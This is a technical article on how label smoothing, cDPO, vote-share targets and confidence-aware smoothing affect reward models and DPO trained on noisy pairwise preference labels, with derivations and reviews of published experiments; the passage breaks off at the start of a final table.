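# Label smoothing and loss correction for training reward models on noisy comparisons

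## How pairwise reward models are trained, and what flipped labels do to them

A reward model is a neural network that reads a prompt and a response and returns one number, the reward, that estimates how good people would find the response. Developers of large language models use it to turn human judgements into a training signal. The judgements are mostly comparisons, in which a person or another language model marks the better of two responses to the same prompt. Some of these marks are wrong. Label smoothing and loss correction change the training loss, the quantity that training minimizes, so that wrong marks do less damage.

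### From comparisons to a policy

Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, describe the usual pipeline, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Developers fine-tune a pretrained language model on example answers, which gives the starting model. They fit a reward model to comparisons. Then they train a copy of the starting model, now called the policy, to write responses with high reward. The policy maximizes the average of

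r(x, y) − β log[π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)],

where r(x, y) is the reward of response y to prompt x, π(y|x) is the probability that the policy gives this response, and π_ref(y|x) is the same probability under the starting model. The second term is a penalty for leaving the starting model, and β > 0 sets its size. The exact solution is known: π(y|x) is proportional to π_ref(y|x) · e^(r(x, y)/β).

In best-of-n selection, the starting model generates n responses, the reward model scores them, and the system returns the highest-scoring one. This method doesn't use reinforcement learning.

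Nearly everyone converts comparisons into numerical rewards using the Bradley–Terry model, which sets the probability that response A beats response B at σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)) is the logistic function. A difference of 0 gives even odds, and a difference of 2.20 gives a probability of 0.9. The probabilities depend only on reward differences, as the textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out, so adding a constant to every reward for one prompt doesn't change them.

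The margin z is the reward of the response labeled better minus the reward of the other. Training minimizes the logistic loss, ℓ(z) = log(1 + e^(−z)), which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to the recorded label. The derivative of the loss is −σ(−z), so each training step raises the margin with a weight of σ(−z), the probability that the model assigns to the opposite label. Suppose the model already orders a pair correctly with a reward difference of 2.20. A correct label gives z = 2.20 and a weight of 0.1, while a wrong label gives z = −2.20 and a weight of 0.9. Wrong labels on clear pairs therefore have the largest weights.

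Direct preference optimization (DPO) uses the policy itself as the reward model. Solving the exact solution above for the reward gives r(x, y) = β log[π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)] plus a term that depends only on the prompt, which cancels when we subtract the rewards of two responses to the same prompt. The remaining term is an implicit reward, and DPO trains the policy by minimizing the logistic loss on the margin of this reward. Any loss written in terms of z therefore works for both explicit reward models and DPO. However, changing the margin in DPO changes the policy directly, while an explicit reward affects the policy only through a later stage.

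### What uniform flips do to the ideal margin

The simplest model of labeling errors is the uniform flip model, in which each correct label has the same probability η < 1/2 of being flipped, regardless of the prompt and responses. *ROPO* (2024), which proposes a noise-tolerant method for preference training, adopts this model as the standard assumption for learning from noisy data, and Chowdhury and colleagues base their correction on it.

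Take a pair A and B, and let p be the probability that a clean mark names A. A recorded mark can name A in two ways. Either the clean mark names A and survives, with probability (1 − η)p, or the clean mark names B and flips, with probability η(1 − p). The sum is

q = η + (1 − 2η)p.

Equivalently, q − 1/2 = (1 − 2η)(p − 1/2). Flips shrink the probability's distance from 1/2 by a fixed factor and keep q on the same side of 1/2 as p.

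The logistic loss on this pair depends on the reward difference u = r(A) − r(B). Averaged over the recorded marks, the loss is qℓ(u) + (1 − q)ℓ(−u), and its derivative is σ(u) − q. It is lowest where σ(u) = q, or u = log(q/(1 − q)). On clean marks, by the same argument, it is lowest at u = log(p/(1 − p)). Qu, Li and Yuan (2026) derive both results for DPO's implicit reward in *Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization Under Noisy Preference Labels*.

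With p = 0.9 and η = 0.2, q is 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.74. The ideal margin falls from log 9 = 2.20 to log(0.74/0.26) = 1.05, less than half, and A still ranks above B. The loss of size is not the same for every pair:

| Clean probability p | Observed probability q at η = 0.2 | Ideal margin, clean marks | Ideal margin, flipped marks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.56 | 0.41 | 0.24 |
| 0.90 | 0.74 | 2.20 | 1.05 |
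| 0.99 | 0.79 | 4.60 | 1.35 |

When 20% of labels are flipped, the ideal reward margin cannot exceed log(0.8/0.2) = 1.39, however strong the clean preference. Flips shrink the ideal margin much more for strong preferences than for weak ones.

With uniform flips, a single scalar reward may be unable to fit the ideal margin for every pair. Suppose A beats B with p = 0.9 and B beats C with p = 0.9. Under Bradley–Terry, the clean margin between A and C is 4.39, the sum of the two steps. With flips, the ideal margins are 1.05 for each step and 1.34 for A against C. Since 1.05 + 1.05 is not 1.34, no reward function can produce all three margins, and training reaches a compromise that depends on which pairs are in the dataset. The claim that uniform flips only shrink the margin is therefore true for each pair separately, but only roughly true for the reward function as a whole.

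Labels may flip more often in one direction than the other. Nishimori, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences*, observe that swapping the positions of two responses also swaps the label, so different flip rates for the first and second positions average out to one uniform rate. In their example, the first response is better in 80% of pairs and half of the labels favouring the second response flip, which is equivalent to a uniform flip rate of 0.1. This averaging evens out flip rates that depend on position, but does hardly anything for those that depend on content. If an annotator favours one system's style regardless of quality, the flipped pairs are those where that system wrote the worse response, and a network can learn to prefer the style.

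### Errors, disagreement and close pairs

A flip rate assumes that each pair has a correct label. Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues (2024), in *VariErr NLI*, separate annotation errors, where someone gives a label for an invalid reason, from human label variation, where people give different labels for valid reasons. *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) calls the first kind noise and the second signal. An annotator who stops paying attention makes errors, but when two people disagree because they want answers of different lengths, neither label needs correcting. The Bradley–Terry model can represent such disagreement, since p = 0.9 can mean that one person in ten actually prefers the other response.

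Real disagreement among annotators is common. Gooding and Mansoor (2023), in *The Impact of Preference Agreement in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, show two summaries that split 22 annotators evenly. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, studied two datasets with several annotators per pair and found opposing preferences in 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2. They attributed more than 75% of the disagreements to factors such as verbosity, complexity and prompts that can be read in more than one way. Explicit reward models trained on these data with the Bradley–Terry loss gave similar reward differences to pairs that divided annotators and pairs on which they agreed, even when the training set included every annotator's label.

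A single label is one draw from q, and even knowing q would not separate annotator error from real differences in preference. For example, q = 0.74 fits p = 0.9 with η = 0.2, p = 0.8 with η = 0.1, or p = 0.74 with no errors. Agreement rates have the same ambiguity. *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (Shen, Sharma and Qin, 2024) cites 73% agreement between annotators on general instructions. That rate would result if every pair had one correct answer and each annotator erred 16% of the time, or if nobody erred and people split 84 to 16 on every pair. According to *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025), the major public preference datasets keep one annotator's label or a single aggregated one.

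*InstanT* (2023) proves that three informative labels per item are necessary and sufficient to identify an item's flip rates, but the proof assumes one true label behind all three. If each annotator has their own preference, the labels are independent draws from q, and collecting more of them reveals only q. Identifying the flip rates then requires information beyond these labels. Weber-Genzel and colleagues had annotators explain their labels and then judge, in a second round, whether each explanation was valid. *CleanRM* (2026), a method for training reward models on noisy feedback, assumes a small set of clean labels.

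Another way to estimate the flip rate η is to ask the same person twice. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) had ten participants repeat 75 comparisons after three days without seeing their earlier choices, and they chose the same side 68.0% of the time. If their preferences didn't change and their errors in the two sessions were independent, the mismatch rate should equal 2η(1 − η), so a 32% mismatch rate gives η = 0.2. This estimate comes from a tiny sample and is probably somewhat high, because switching to "about the same" also counts as a mismatch. Participants repeated 73.9% of their "much better" choices but 58.6% of their "slightly better" ones. The same formula gives flip rates of about 0.15 and 0.29 for these.

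So errors are concentrated on pairs whose true rewards are close. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) builds this pattern into its simulated annotators, following models from psychology. The probability of a correct label is σ(kΔ), where Δ is the true gap in reward and k measures annotation quality. If errors take exactly this form, the recorded labels still follow Bradley–Terry with every reward multiplied by k, so plain training learns the correct order but at a different scale.

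Flipped labels do more harm when their rate η varies from pair to pair and exceeds one half on some pairs. The formula for q still holds with each pair's own rate, but the order of those pairs reverses. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (2024) assumes that this happens in practice and treats most labels as wrong in the 10% of its data with the smallest mean preference difference.

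Estimates of the flip rate for whole datasets are uncertain. In *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) ran error-detection software on five public datasets. It flagged from 1.4% of the samples in PKU-SafeRLHF to 48% in SHP, which comes from Reddit, but nobody verified the flags. A uniform flip rate of 0.48 would shrink every preference to 4% of its original distance from even odds, so it seems more likely that the software also flagged hard pairs and honest disagreement.

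### Why memorized flips are worse than the ideal case

The ideal margin of 1.05 describes a model fitted to the average of many labels on each pair. With only one label per pair, the loss ℓ(z) keeps falling as z grows, whether the label is right or wrong, so it has no minimum at any finite margin. Sharing parameters across pairs limits z, because labels on similar pairs offset one another. A network large enough to fit each pair separately doesn't have this limit, so it can give a flipped pair a large margin in the wrong direction, where the ideal solution would have kept the right order with a small margin.

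Pan and colleagues and *CleanRM* both argue that plain training memorizes errors. They start from a formula that splits the expected loss on a pair into the loss on the correct label, weighted by 1 − η, and the loss on the wrong label, weighted by η. The formula alone does not imply memorization. With η = 0.2, it gives the ideal case, where the margins are smaller but the order is still right. Memorization also requires spare capacity and few labels per pair.

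There is some evidence that reward models can fit flipped labels and that they memorize individual training pairs. *PaTaRM* (2025), which proposes a competing kind of reward model, retrained a Bradley–Terry model on randomly flipped labels. The model fitted the noisy data, but its peak performance declined and it ended up at chance level. In *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026) trained a one-billion-parameter reward model on 25 random subsets of the same data and compared its predictions for each pair with and without that pair in the training set. The model memorized most pairs, especially easy ones with a large gap in users' ratings. The experiment did not examine flipped pairs, so it shows that the model has the capacity to memorize comparisons, but not how much of that capacity mislabeled pairs would take up.

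Plain training can produce large reward differences in the wrong direction. In *Beyond Binary Preferences*, Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained an explicit Bradley–Terry model on HelpSteer2 with no added noise and tested it on RewardBench, a standard set of comparisons. The model misordered 433 pairs, with an average reward difference of 3.8 and some differences as large as 20. A difference of 20 in the wrong direction corresponds to a probability of about two in a billion for the correct answer.

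### Order, calibration and scale

Shen and colleagues deliberately flipped labels in four public datasets and trained explicit reward models with 350 million to 7 billion parameters. With 30% of labels flipped, the models kept between 79% and 95% of their peak accuracy. Guessing scores 50%, so keeping 79% could leave a model only slightly better than chance. For example, a model with a peak accuracy of 70% would fall to 55%. Predicted probabilities drifted towards 0.5, as the formula for q implies. Although noise lowered accuracy, it improved calibration on the UltraFeedback dataset, where the calibration error, a measure of the gap between predicted and actual frequencies, fell from 0.183 to 0.086.

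A claim that a loss "handles noise" can therefore refer to three different outcomes. One is order, meaning how often the model ranks the better response higher on pairs with clean labels. The labels have to be clean because, by the same formula as before, a model that orders 90% of pairs correctly agrees with only 74% of test labels flipped at a rate of 0.2.

Another is calibration, which is how closely predicted probabilities match how often the preferences occur. This also depends on whether one means the recorded preferences or people's actual ones. In the worked example, a model that predicts 0.74 is perfectly calibrated to the recorded labels but far off from people's actual preferences, since they choose A 90% of the time.

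The last is reward scale, the overall size of reward differences. Doubling every reward doesn't change the order or the best-of-n choice, but it changes every predicted probability other than one half and, in reinforcement learning, has the same effect as halving β. Nishimori and colleagues prove that if a reward has the correct order, the optimal policy under the penalty improves on the starting model. The proof doesn't quantify the improvement, which also depends on scale.

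## Label smoothing with one fixed weight

The plain logistic loss treats every recorded label as certain, giving the response marked better a target probability of 1 and the response marked worse a target of 0. Label smoothing changes these targets to 1 − α and α, where α is a small constant. Szegedy and colleagues introduced the technique for image classifiers in 2016. It is easy to use because α is the same for every pair, so nobody has to find out which labels are wrong.

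### The smoothed loss and its target margin

For a margin z, the smoothed loss is

(1 − α)ℓ(z) + αℓ(−z).

The first term is the loss for the recorded label and the second is the loss for the opposite label. Because log(1 + e^z) = z + log(1 + e^(−z)), the second loss is ℓ(−z) = ℓ(z) + z. Substituting this gives

(1 − α)ℓ(z) + α[ℓ(z) + z] = ℓ(z) + αz.

The label-smoothed loss is therefore the plain loss plus α times the margin. *GRAM* (Wang, Gan and colleagues, 2025) derives the same identity for a reward model that compares two responses directly, and describes the second term as regularization.

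The derivative of the smoothed loss is −σ(−z) + α, so each training step raises the margin with a weight of σ(−z) − α. This is the plain weight minus a constant. It reaches zero where σ(−z) = α, which gives a target margin of

z = log((1 − α)/α).

The target margin is 2.20 at α = 0.1, 2.94 at α = 0.05 and 4.60 at α = 0.01. When the margin exceeds the target, the weight is negative and the training step lowers the margin.

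| Margin z | Plain weight σ(−z) | Smoothed weight at α = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| −5.00 | 0.99 | 0.89 |
| −2.20 | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| 2.20 | 0.10 | 0.00 |
| 5.00 | 0.01 | −0.09 |

When the model already orders a clear pair correctly, with a reward difference of 2.20, smoothing lowers the weight of a wrong label from 0.90 to 0.80 and the weight of a correct label from 0.10 to zero. Smoothing therefore reduces the weight of correct labels by a larger proportion than that of wrong ones, so any benefit it has cannot come from favouring correct labels.

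The smoothed loss also has a minimum above zero (0.33 at α = 0.1), whereas the plain loss approaches zero as the margin grows.

Authors specify the amount of smoothing in two ways, which makes their numbers hard to compare. Some report α directly. Others report the weight they give to 0.5 when averaging it with the label, so "10% smoothing" turns a label of 1 into a target of 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.95, which corresponds to α = 0.05.

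### Smoothing adds to the flips

If a share q of the recorded labels on a pair names response A, the average smoothed target for A is

(1 − α)q + α(1 − q) = α + (1 − 2α)q.

This is the formula for uniform flips with α in place of η, so on average smoothing has the same effect as flipping a further share α of the labels at random.

In the running example, p = 0.9 and η = 0.2 give q = 0.74. Smoothing with α = 0.2 lowers the target to 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.74 = 0.644, and the ideal margin falls from 1.05 to log(0.644/0.356) = 0.59. The flips and the smoothing combine into a single flip rate of η + α − 2ηα = 0.32, so a model trained with smoothing on data with 20% flips has the same ideal solution as a model trained without smoothing on data with 32% flips.

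| Clean probability p | Clean margin | With flips, η = 0.2 | Flips and α = 0.1 | Flips and α = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.41 | 0.24 | 0.19 | 0.14 |
| 0.90 | 2.20 | 1.05 | 0.81 | 0.59 |
| 0.99 | 4.60 | 1.35 | 1.02 | 0.74 |

Smoothing preserves the order within each pair for any α below one half. Restoring the clean margin would require a negative weight, α = −η/(1 − 2η), which is −1/3 in this example. Smoothing with that weight is the same as applying the unbiased correction.

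### How smoothing can still help a finite network

When a network memorizes a flipped label, plain training keeps widening the reward difference in the wrong direction. The smoothed loss stops this growth at its target, but the pair stays in the wrong order. At α = 0.1, the difference settles at 2.20, so the correct answer still has a probability of 0.1.

Label smoothing can improve a network's ranking only on pairs other than the ones it has memorized. The network's reward for a new response depends on what it learned from similar ones, so an extreme margin on a memorized pair can affect new pairs. For example, suppose a network trains on five similar pairs. Four have correct labels and margins of 2 in the right direction, and the fifth has a flipped label and a margin of 10 in the wrong direction. If the network roughly averages these margins on a new pair, it gets −0.4 and ranks the responses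 wrongly. If the fifth margin is capped at 2.20, the average is 1.16 and the ranking is correct. Real networks don't average this neatly, so the example shows only that a cap can help.

When margins are small, smoothing changes little besides the scale of the rewards. Near z = 0, the smoothed loss is approximately log 2 − (1/2 − α)z + z²/8. For a reward that is linear in its parameters, minimizing this approximation gives the unsmoothed solution multiplied by 1 − 2α. Every reward shrinks by the same factor (0.8 at α = 0.1), so the order of every pair stays the same. Smoothing should therefore improve accuracy mainly where the network is overconfident, that is, where training without smoothing would produce large margins.

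In *Does Label Smoothing Mitigate Label Noise?* (2020), Lukasik and colleagues had also asked how label smoothing, which looks like added noise, could help image classifiers learn from noisy labels. In their experiments, it was competitive with corrections designed for noisy labels, and they attributed this to regularization.

### cDPO and the setting in training libraries

In 2023 Eric Mitchell, one of the developers of DPO, circulated a short note on DPO with noisy preferences. It proposes conservative DPO, or cDPO, whose loss is

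−(1 − α) log σ(z) − α log σ(−z),

where z is the margin of DPO's implicit reward. Since −log σ(z) = ℓ(z), this is the smoothed loss exactly, and everything derived above carries over. Training widens the gap between the two responses until the implicit reward gives the recorded label a probability of 1 − α, and then stops. IPO, another variant of DPO, also aims at a finite margin but uses a squared loss.

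Mitchell motivates the loss by supposing that each label is wrong with a small probability and using that probability as α. The supposition is reasonable, but using the probability as α counts the errors twice. If everyone truly prefers A and 20% of labels flip, then 80% of the recorded labels favor A, and plain training on many such labels already leads the model to predict 0.8. Giving each recorded label a target of 0.8 lowers the average target for A to 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68, so the method makes predictions more conservative rather than correcting for the noise.

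The cap is looser for a policy than it first appears, because DPO multiplies the log-probability ratios by β. With β = 0.1 and α = 0.1, the margin reaches 2.20 only when the log ratios differ by 22. At that point, the odds of the preferred response against the other have grown by a factor of 9^10, about 3.5 billion, relative to the starting model. Spread over a few hundred tokens, this is a modest change per token. According to the documentation of TRL, a widely used open-source training library, DPO usually widens the margin by suppressing the worse response rather than by making the better one more likely. cDPO limits this suppression.

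That documentation, Hugging Face's *DPO Trainer*, lists a setting called `label_smoothing` with a default of 0.0, so users get no smoothing unless they ask for it. The list of available losses has no entry named cDPO. The setting's description covers two other losses:

- For `robust`, the unbiased correction, the value is the assumed flip rate. It must be at least 0 and below 0.5, and the suggested value is 0.1.
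- For `exo_pair`, a different preference loss, the value must be above zero, and the suggested value is 0.001.

The description doesn't cover what the setting does under the default loss, `sigmoid`, so anyone who wants cDPO should check the installed version's code first. Setting it to 0.1 with `robust` has the opposite effect to cDPO, because the correction raises the ideal margin while smoothing lowers it. The configuration also includes `label_smoothing_factor`, which also defaults to 0.0. This is a general option inherited from the library's ordinary trainer and is unrelated to preference pairs.

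### Tests on explicit reward models

*B-Pref* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2021) includes an early test of label smoothing in simulated robotics. Its benchmark replaces the human teacher with a program that compares two short clips of behaviour and uses the task's true reward to pick the better one. One version of the program gives the wrong answer 10% of the time. In the smoothing experiment, a simulated walker learned from 500 of that version's answers, so about 50 were wrong. The reward model was an ensemble of three small networks, and the smoothed target was 0.95 (α = 0.05).

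Lee and colleagues found only marginal gains in the trained walker's true reward across five runs, and they conclude that smoothing is not effective against corrupted labels. There was room for improvement, because the same learning algorithm often did poorly with teachers that made errors. The limits on the reward model's output didn't make smoothing redundant either. Each network's reward per time step lies between −1 and 1, but a clip lasts 50 steps, so the margin between two clips could reach 100, far above the target of 2.94. The result is direct evidence about known, uniform flips, but it comes from one task with one value of α. The comparison also measures only final behaviour, so it doesn't separate effects on the reward model's ordering from effects on its scale.

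*Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* reports more favourable results for language models. The team trained ten reward models with 7 billion parameters on HH-RLHF, a public dataset of about 170,000 comparisons on helpfulness and harmlessness, and used the mean margin across the ten to measure preference strength. About a quarter of the training pairs had a negative mean, so on average the models scored the rejected response higher even though they had trained on those labels. A comparison with GPT-4 on held-out data supports the measure. GPT-4 agreed with 95.6% of the original labels for the 500 pairs with the highest mean margins, 54.4% for pairs with means near zero, and 16.4% for the 500 pairs with the lowest.

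The effect of soft labels depended on which pairs the team used:

- On the strongest tenth of the data, plain training drove the loss quickly to zero while the validation loss rose. Soft labels kept the training loss above zero and improved accuracy substantially.
- On a band of pairs with almost no preference either way, soft labels had almost no effect.
- On the weakest tenth, where most labels are probably wrong, soft labels reduced the harm, as did reversing the labels.

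The derivations above account for the first two results. Margins grow largest on strong pairs, so the cap matters most there. Where the labels split evenly, q is already close to one half, so smoothing it toward one half changes it little. On the weakest tenth, where most labels are wrong, smoothing with α below one half cannot make the majority right and can only make the model learn less from those labels. The report does not state the value of α.

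For reinforcement learning, the team compared a plainly trained reward model with four modified ones. One modified model used an extra margin term on all pairs, and another added smoothing on pairs with a negative mean strength. Comparing these two isolates the effect of smoothing fairly well. The team then trained policies with proximal policy optimization (PPO), the usual algorithm for RLHF, without the penalty for moving away from the starting model. With the plain and margin-only reward models, the policy's distance from the starting model rose sharply late in training and fluctuated. It grew steadily with the reward model that added smoothing, as it did with the two trained on reversed labels.

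The judgements of quality are less informative about smoothing. GPT-4 compared responses on 100 harmful and 100 ordinary prompts. All four modified reward models clearly beat plain training on the harmful prompts and improved less on the ordinary ones. One of the four used only a margin, so smoothing alone does not explain the gains. The smoothing also covered only suspect pairs, so these runs provide little evidence about using one fixed weight for every pair. The team adds the condition that one must be able to identify the noisy labels accurately.

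The strongest claim for uniform smoothing is in *GRAM*, where Wang and colleagues call it critical. Their reward model is generative: a language model reads the prompt and both responses and predicts the token "A" or "B". Its margin is the difference between the scores of those two tokens, and the algebra of smoothing is unchanged. Training has two stages. The model first learns to write both responses, without using preference labels, and then learns to predict the preferred one with α = 0.1. The ablation with a 3-billion-parameter model gave these accuracies in percent:

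| Model | Smoothing | Test data like the training data | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generative baseline | None | 65.3 | 78.8 |
| Generative baseline | Ordinary | 66.2 | 79.0 |
| Generative baseline | GRAM's version | 66.7 | 80.2 |
| GRAM | None | 68.4 | 82.1 |
| GRAM | Ordinary | 69.1 | 82.5 |
| GRAM | GRAM's version | 70.6 | 83.6 |

GRAM's version of label smoothing divides the probability between the two label tokens only. The ordinary version presumably spreads it over the model's whole vocabulary. If so, only GRAM's version is the loss discussed here.

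The differences all favor smoothing, but "critical" overstates them. Smoothing adds 1.5 points to GRAM's score on RewardBench, while the first training stage adds 3.9 points in a separate ablation. The table's first column is based on about 1,000 test pairs, so each accuracy has a sampling error of roughly 1.5 points, and the table reports only one figure per setting. With an 8-billion-parameter baseline, ordinary smoothing raised the RewardBench score by 0.7 points but lowered the score on HHH-Alignment, a test of helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, by 0.8.

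Wang and colleagues chose α = 0.1 after comparing several values on the same test sets, which tends to inflate the chosen value's results. They also describe the in-distribution results inconsistently, saying that accuracy rises up to α = 0.1 but peaks near 0.01. On RewardBench, performance peaked at 0.1. The experiment added no flipped labels, so it shows better generalization on ordinary data but doesn't measure how well the method handles a known error rate.

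### Why the results differ

These experiments changed several things at once:

| Source | Reward model | Smoothed pairs | Known flips | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues | Small networks, simulated walker | All, α = 0.05 | 10% | Marginal gains |
| *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* | 7B language model, one score per response | Suspect pairs only, in the PPO runs | None added | Steadier PPO |
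| Wang and colleagues | 3B and 8B generative models | All, α = 0.1 | None added | Small gains in accuracy |

The evidence does not cover the case that matters most in practice, which is uniform label smoothing for an ordinary language reward model trained on a full dataset with a known share of flipped labels.

Overfitting explains part of the difference. With 32 pairs per training step, the first pass through HH-RLHF's training data ends at about step 4,800. The plain model's accuracy on the original validation labels peaked around step 4,500 and then declined, roughly when the model started to see pairs for the second time, so there was overfitting for smoothing to prevent. Wang and colleagues trained for a single pass in each stage, which leaves less time for memorization, and their gains were small. The walker experiment doesn't fit this explanation well, because its training reused a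 few hundred answers many times, which should encourage memorization, yet smoothing hardly helped. Averaging three networks may have already removed much of the damage, or a target of 2.94 may have been too loose, but nobody has tested either possibility.

The effect of smoothing probably also depends on how much the labels disagree. In *To Smooth or Not?*, Wei and colleagues found that the advantage of smoothing in classification disappears when many labels are wrong, because the observed labels are already spread out and smoothing spreads them further. Preference data seem to have this problem. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* cites agreement of about 63% between Anthropic's researchers and its crowd workers. If every pair split in the same proportion, q would be about 0.75 and the ideal margin would be 1.1, well below the 2.20 at which smoothing with α = 0.1 stops raising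 a single label's margin. Smoothing would then shrink the margins of a model that averages over similar pairs without giving it any protection.

Wang and colleagues found that ordinary label smoothing improved the trained policy. After PPO with the 8-billion-parameter generative baseline as reward model, the policy won 6.75% of comparisons in an automatic evaluation, and with ordinary smoothing it won 8.82%. The gap was similar after adjusting for response length, at 5.80% against 7.94%. An earlier finding from classification would suggest the opposite effect. *When Does Label Smoothing Help?* (Müller, Kornblith and Hinton, 2019) reported that smoothing improved accuracy and calibration but made networks poorer teachers for other networks, because it erased information about how similar the classes were. A reward model is a kind of teacher, and smoothing pulls every memorized pair towards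 the same margin, however strong or weak the real preference is.

The PPO gain may come from the form of this model's reward, which is a predicted probability between 0 and 1. An overconfident model gives nearly every clearly good response a value close to 1. Wang and colleagues standardize the rewards during PPO, which removes differences in overall scale but cannot restore distinctions lost at the top of the range. Smoothing preserves more of those distinctions by keeping the probabilities away from the extremes. A conventional reward model outputs an unbounded number and doesn't have this problem, so the gain may not carry over to it.

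## Soft targets that differ from pair to pair

Label smoothing with α = 0.1 sets a target margin of 2.20 for every pair. For a clear pair with p = 0.99, that is less than half the clean margin of 4.60. For a near tie with p = 0.6, it is more than five times the clean margin of 0.41. A fixed α therefore makes the reward margins too small on clear pairs and, when a network memorizes single labels, still allows margins that are too large on near ties.

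The alternative is to give each pair its own target. If t is the target probability for response A and u = r(A) − r(B), the loss is

tℓ(u) + (1 − t)ℓ(−u).

The loss is lowest at u = log(t/(1 − t)), and each training step raises u with a weight of t − σ(u). The difficulty is finding t, which can come from several annotators or from the model being trained.

### Shares of annotator votes

Suppose five annotators compare A and B, and four choose A. A majority label discards the dissenting vote and sets the target at 1. Using the vote share instead sets the target at 0.8, which gives an ideal margin of log 4 = 1.39. The resulting loss, 0.8ℓ(u) + 0.2ℓ(−u), is the plain logistic loss averaged over the five votes.

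A target of 0.8 counts dissenting votes whether they are slips or real preferences, so it estimates q, which includes label errors, rather than p, which doesn't. If annotators' labels flip 10% of the time, an expected share of 0.8 corresponds to p = (0.8 − 0.1)/0.8 = 0.875. *Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* (2024), which adapts DPO to soft labels, suggests adjusting for a known flip rate by mixing the share with its complement, here 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74. If the votes already contain the flips, this moves the target further from p and counts the errors twice, as cDPO does when it uses the flip rate as α.

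Five votes are also a small sample. At q = 0.8 the vote share has a standard error of 0.18, and a 4-to-1 split occurs 26% of the time even when q is 0.6. All five annotators agree in 33% of cases at q = 0.8. The target is then 1, which no finite margin reaches, so vote shares do not stop a network from memorizing unanimous pairs. A standard statistical remedy is to add one imaginary vote to each side, which lowers the target for a 5-to-0 vote from 1 to 6/7 = 0.86.

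Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, train explicit reward models on vote shares and argue that Bradley–Terry with a scalar reward can express disagreement only by shrinking the margin. A 3-to-2 split, for example, gives a target margin of 0.41 whether people find the responses about equally good or hold strong and opposite views.

Fang and colleagues give each response a mean reward and a standard deviation. The probability of preferring A is Φ(difference in means / combined standard deviation), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If 60% of annotators prefer A, the difference could be 0.25 with a combined deviation of 1, or 1 with a combined deviation of 4. We can't tell which from votes alone, because multiplying all means and deviations by the same number leaves every probability unchanged. Fang and colleagues therefore add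 two labels per response, which record whether its quality passes a low and a high threshold, and prove that these labels determine the mean and standard deviation. They report better reward models and better policies, with both PPO and best-of-n selection, on four datasets where annotators disagree. The threshold labels come from other reward models or from language models acting as judges, so part of the gain may come from this extra supervision.

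Since most public datasets don't keep individual votes, developers also use substitutes, such as the strength of a single annotator's preference. Afsharrad and colleagues describe a method from Gunter and colleagues (2024) that can assign targets such as 0.95, 0.85, 0.75 and 0.65 to four ratings from "significantly better" to "negligibly better", which gives target margins of 2.94, 1.73, 1.10 and 0.62. Afsharrad and colleagues object that these numbers aren't derived from a model of how annotators choose a rating, and that developers must retune them whenever the rating scale changes. Their own method learns the boundaries between ratings from the data.

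Another substitute is a language model's confidence. In the experiments on geometric averaging, PaLM 2-L compared the two responses, and the targets came from the probabilities it gave to "(1)" and "(2)", averaged over both orders of the responses. These targets measure one model's certainty, which may not match the share of people who agree. On the standard datasets, most of them lay between 0.95 and 1, so they hardly differed from the targets that a small fixed α would give. The team had to construct pairs of more closely matched responses to get a wider range of targets.

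### Confidence Aware Label Smoothing

Huang, Sharma and Mao (2024), in *Enhancing Language Model Alignment*, ask which smoothing weight suits a pair that has only one label. They treat the gradient from that label as a noisy estimate of the gradient from the true probability p. Their analysis does not include separate label flips, so p is also the probability that the recorded label is A.

With smoothing, the target is 1 − α when the label names A and α when it names B. Compared with the ideal target p, it has a bias of α(1 − 2p) and a variance of (1 − 2α)²p(1 − p). At α = 0 there is no bias but the variance is at its largest. At α = 1/2 the variance vanishes because the target is always 1/2. The expected squared error is

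α²(1 − 2p)² + (1 − 2α)²p(1 − p).

Setting the derivative to zero and using (1 − 2p)² + 4p(1 − p) = 1 gives α = 2p(1 − p). This is 0.02 for a clear pair with p = 0.99 but 0.48 for a near tie with p = 0.6, where the label has almost no effect on the soft target.

The formula is optimal for a single label. Averaging many labels reduces the variance but not the bias. For the average of 100 independent labels at p = 0.9, the same calculation gives α = 0.003 instead of 0.18. A network that pools many similar pairs should therefore need much less smoothing than the formula gives. Huang and colleagues list the difficulty of extending their analysis to larger batches as a limitation.

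They also derive a smaller weight, α = min(p, 1 − p), which maximizes the chance that a single label gives exactly the right gradient. In simulated logistic regressions that used the true p to set α, this weight had a lower average test loss than both 2p(1 − p) and no smoothing. Confidence Aware Label Smoothing, or CALS, estimates this smaller weight during DPO training:

1. The policy's implicit reward gives a preference probability for each pair in a batch.
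2. The algorithm groups pairs by how far this probability lies from 1/2, so predictions of 0.85 and 0.15 for the response marked better fall in the same bin.
3. For each bin, it counts how often the labels so far have contradicted the model's favoured response. This fraction, averaged with a starting value, becomes the bin's α.

Suppose a bin contains 1,000 pairs with predictions between 0.8 and 0.9, and the labels contradict the model on 250 of them. Ignoring the starting value, α is 0.25, whereas the model's confidence implies about 0.15. An overconfident model therefore gets more smoothing. The method adds almost no computation because training already produces the predictions.

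If the estimates are accurate, training settles at a probability of 1 − 2p(1 − p) for the preferred response, which is the chance that two independent labels agree. This is closer to 1/2 than p is:

| True probability p | α = 2p(1 − p) | α = min(p, 1 − p) | CALS probability | CALS margin | Clean margin |
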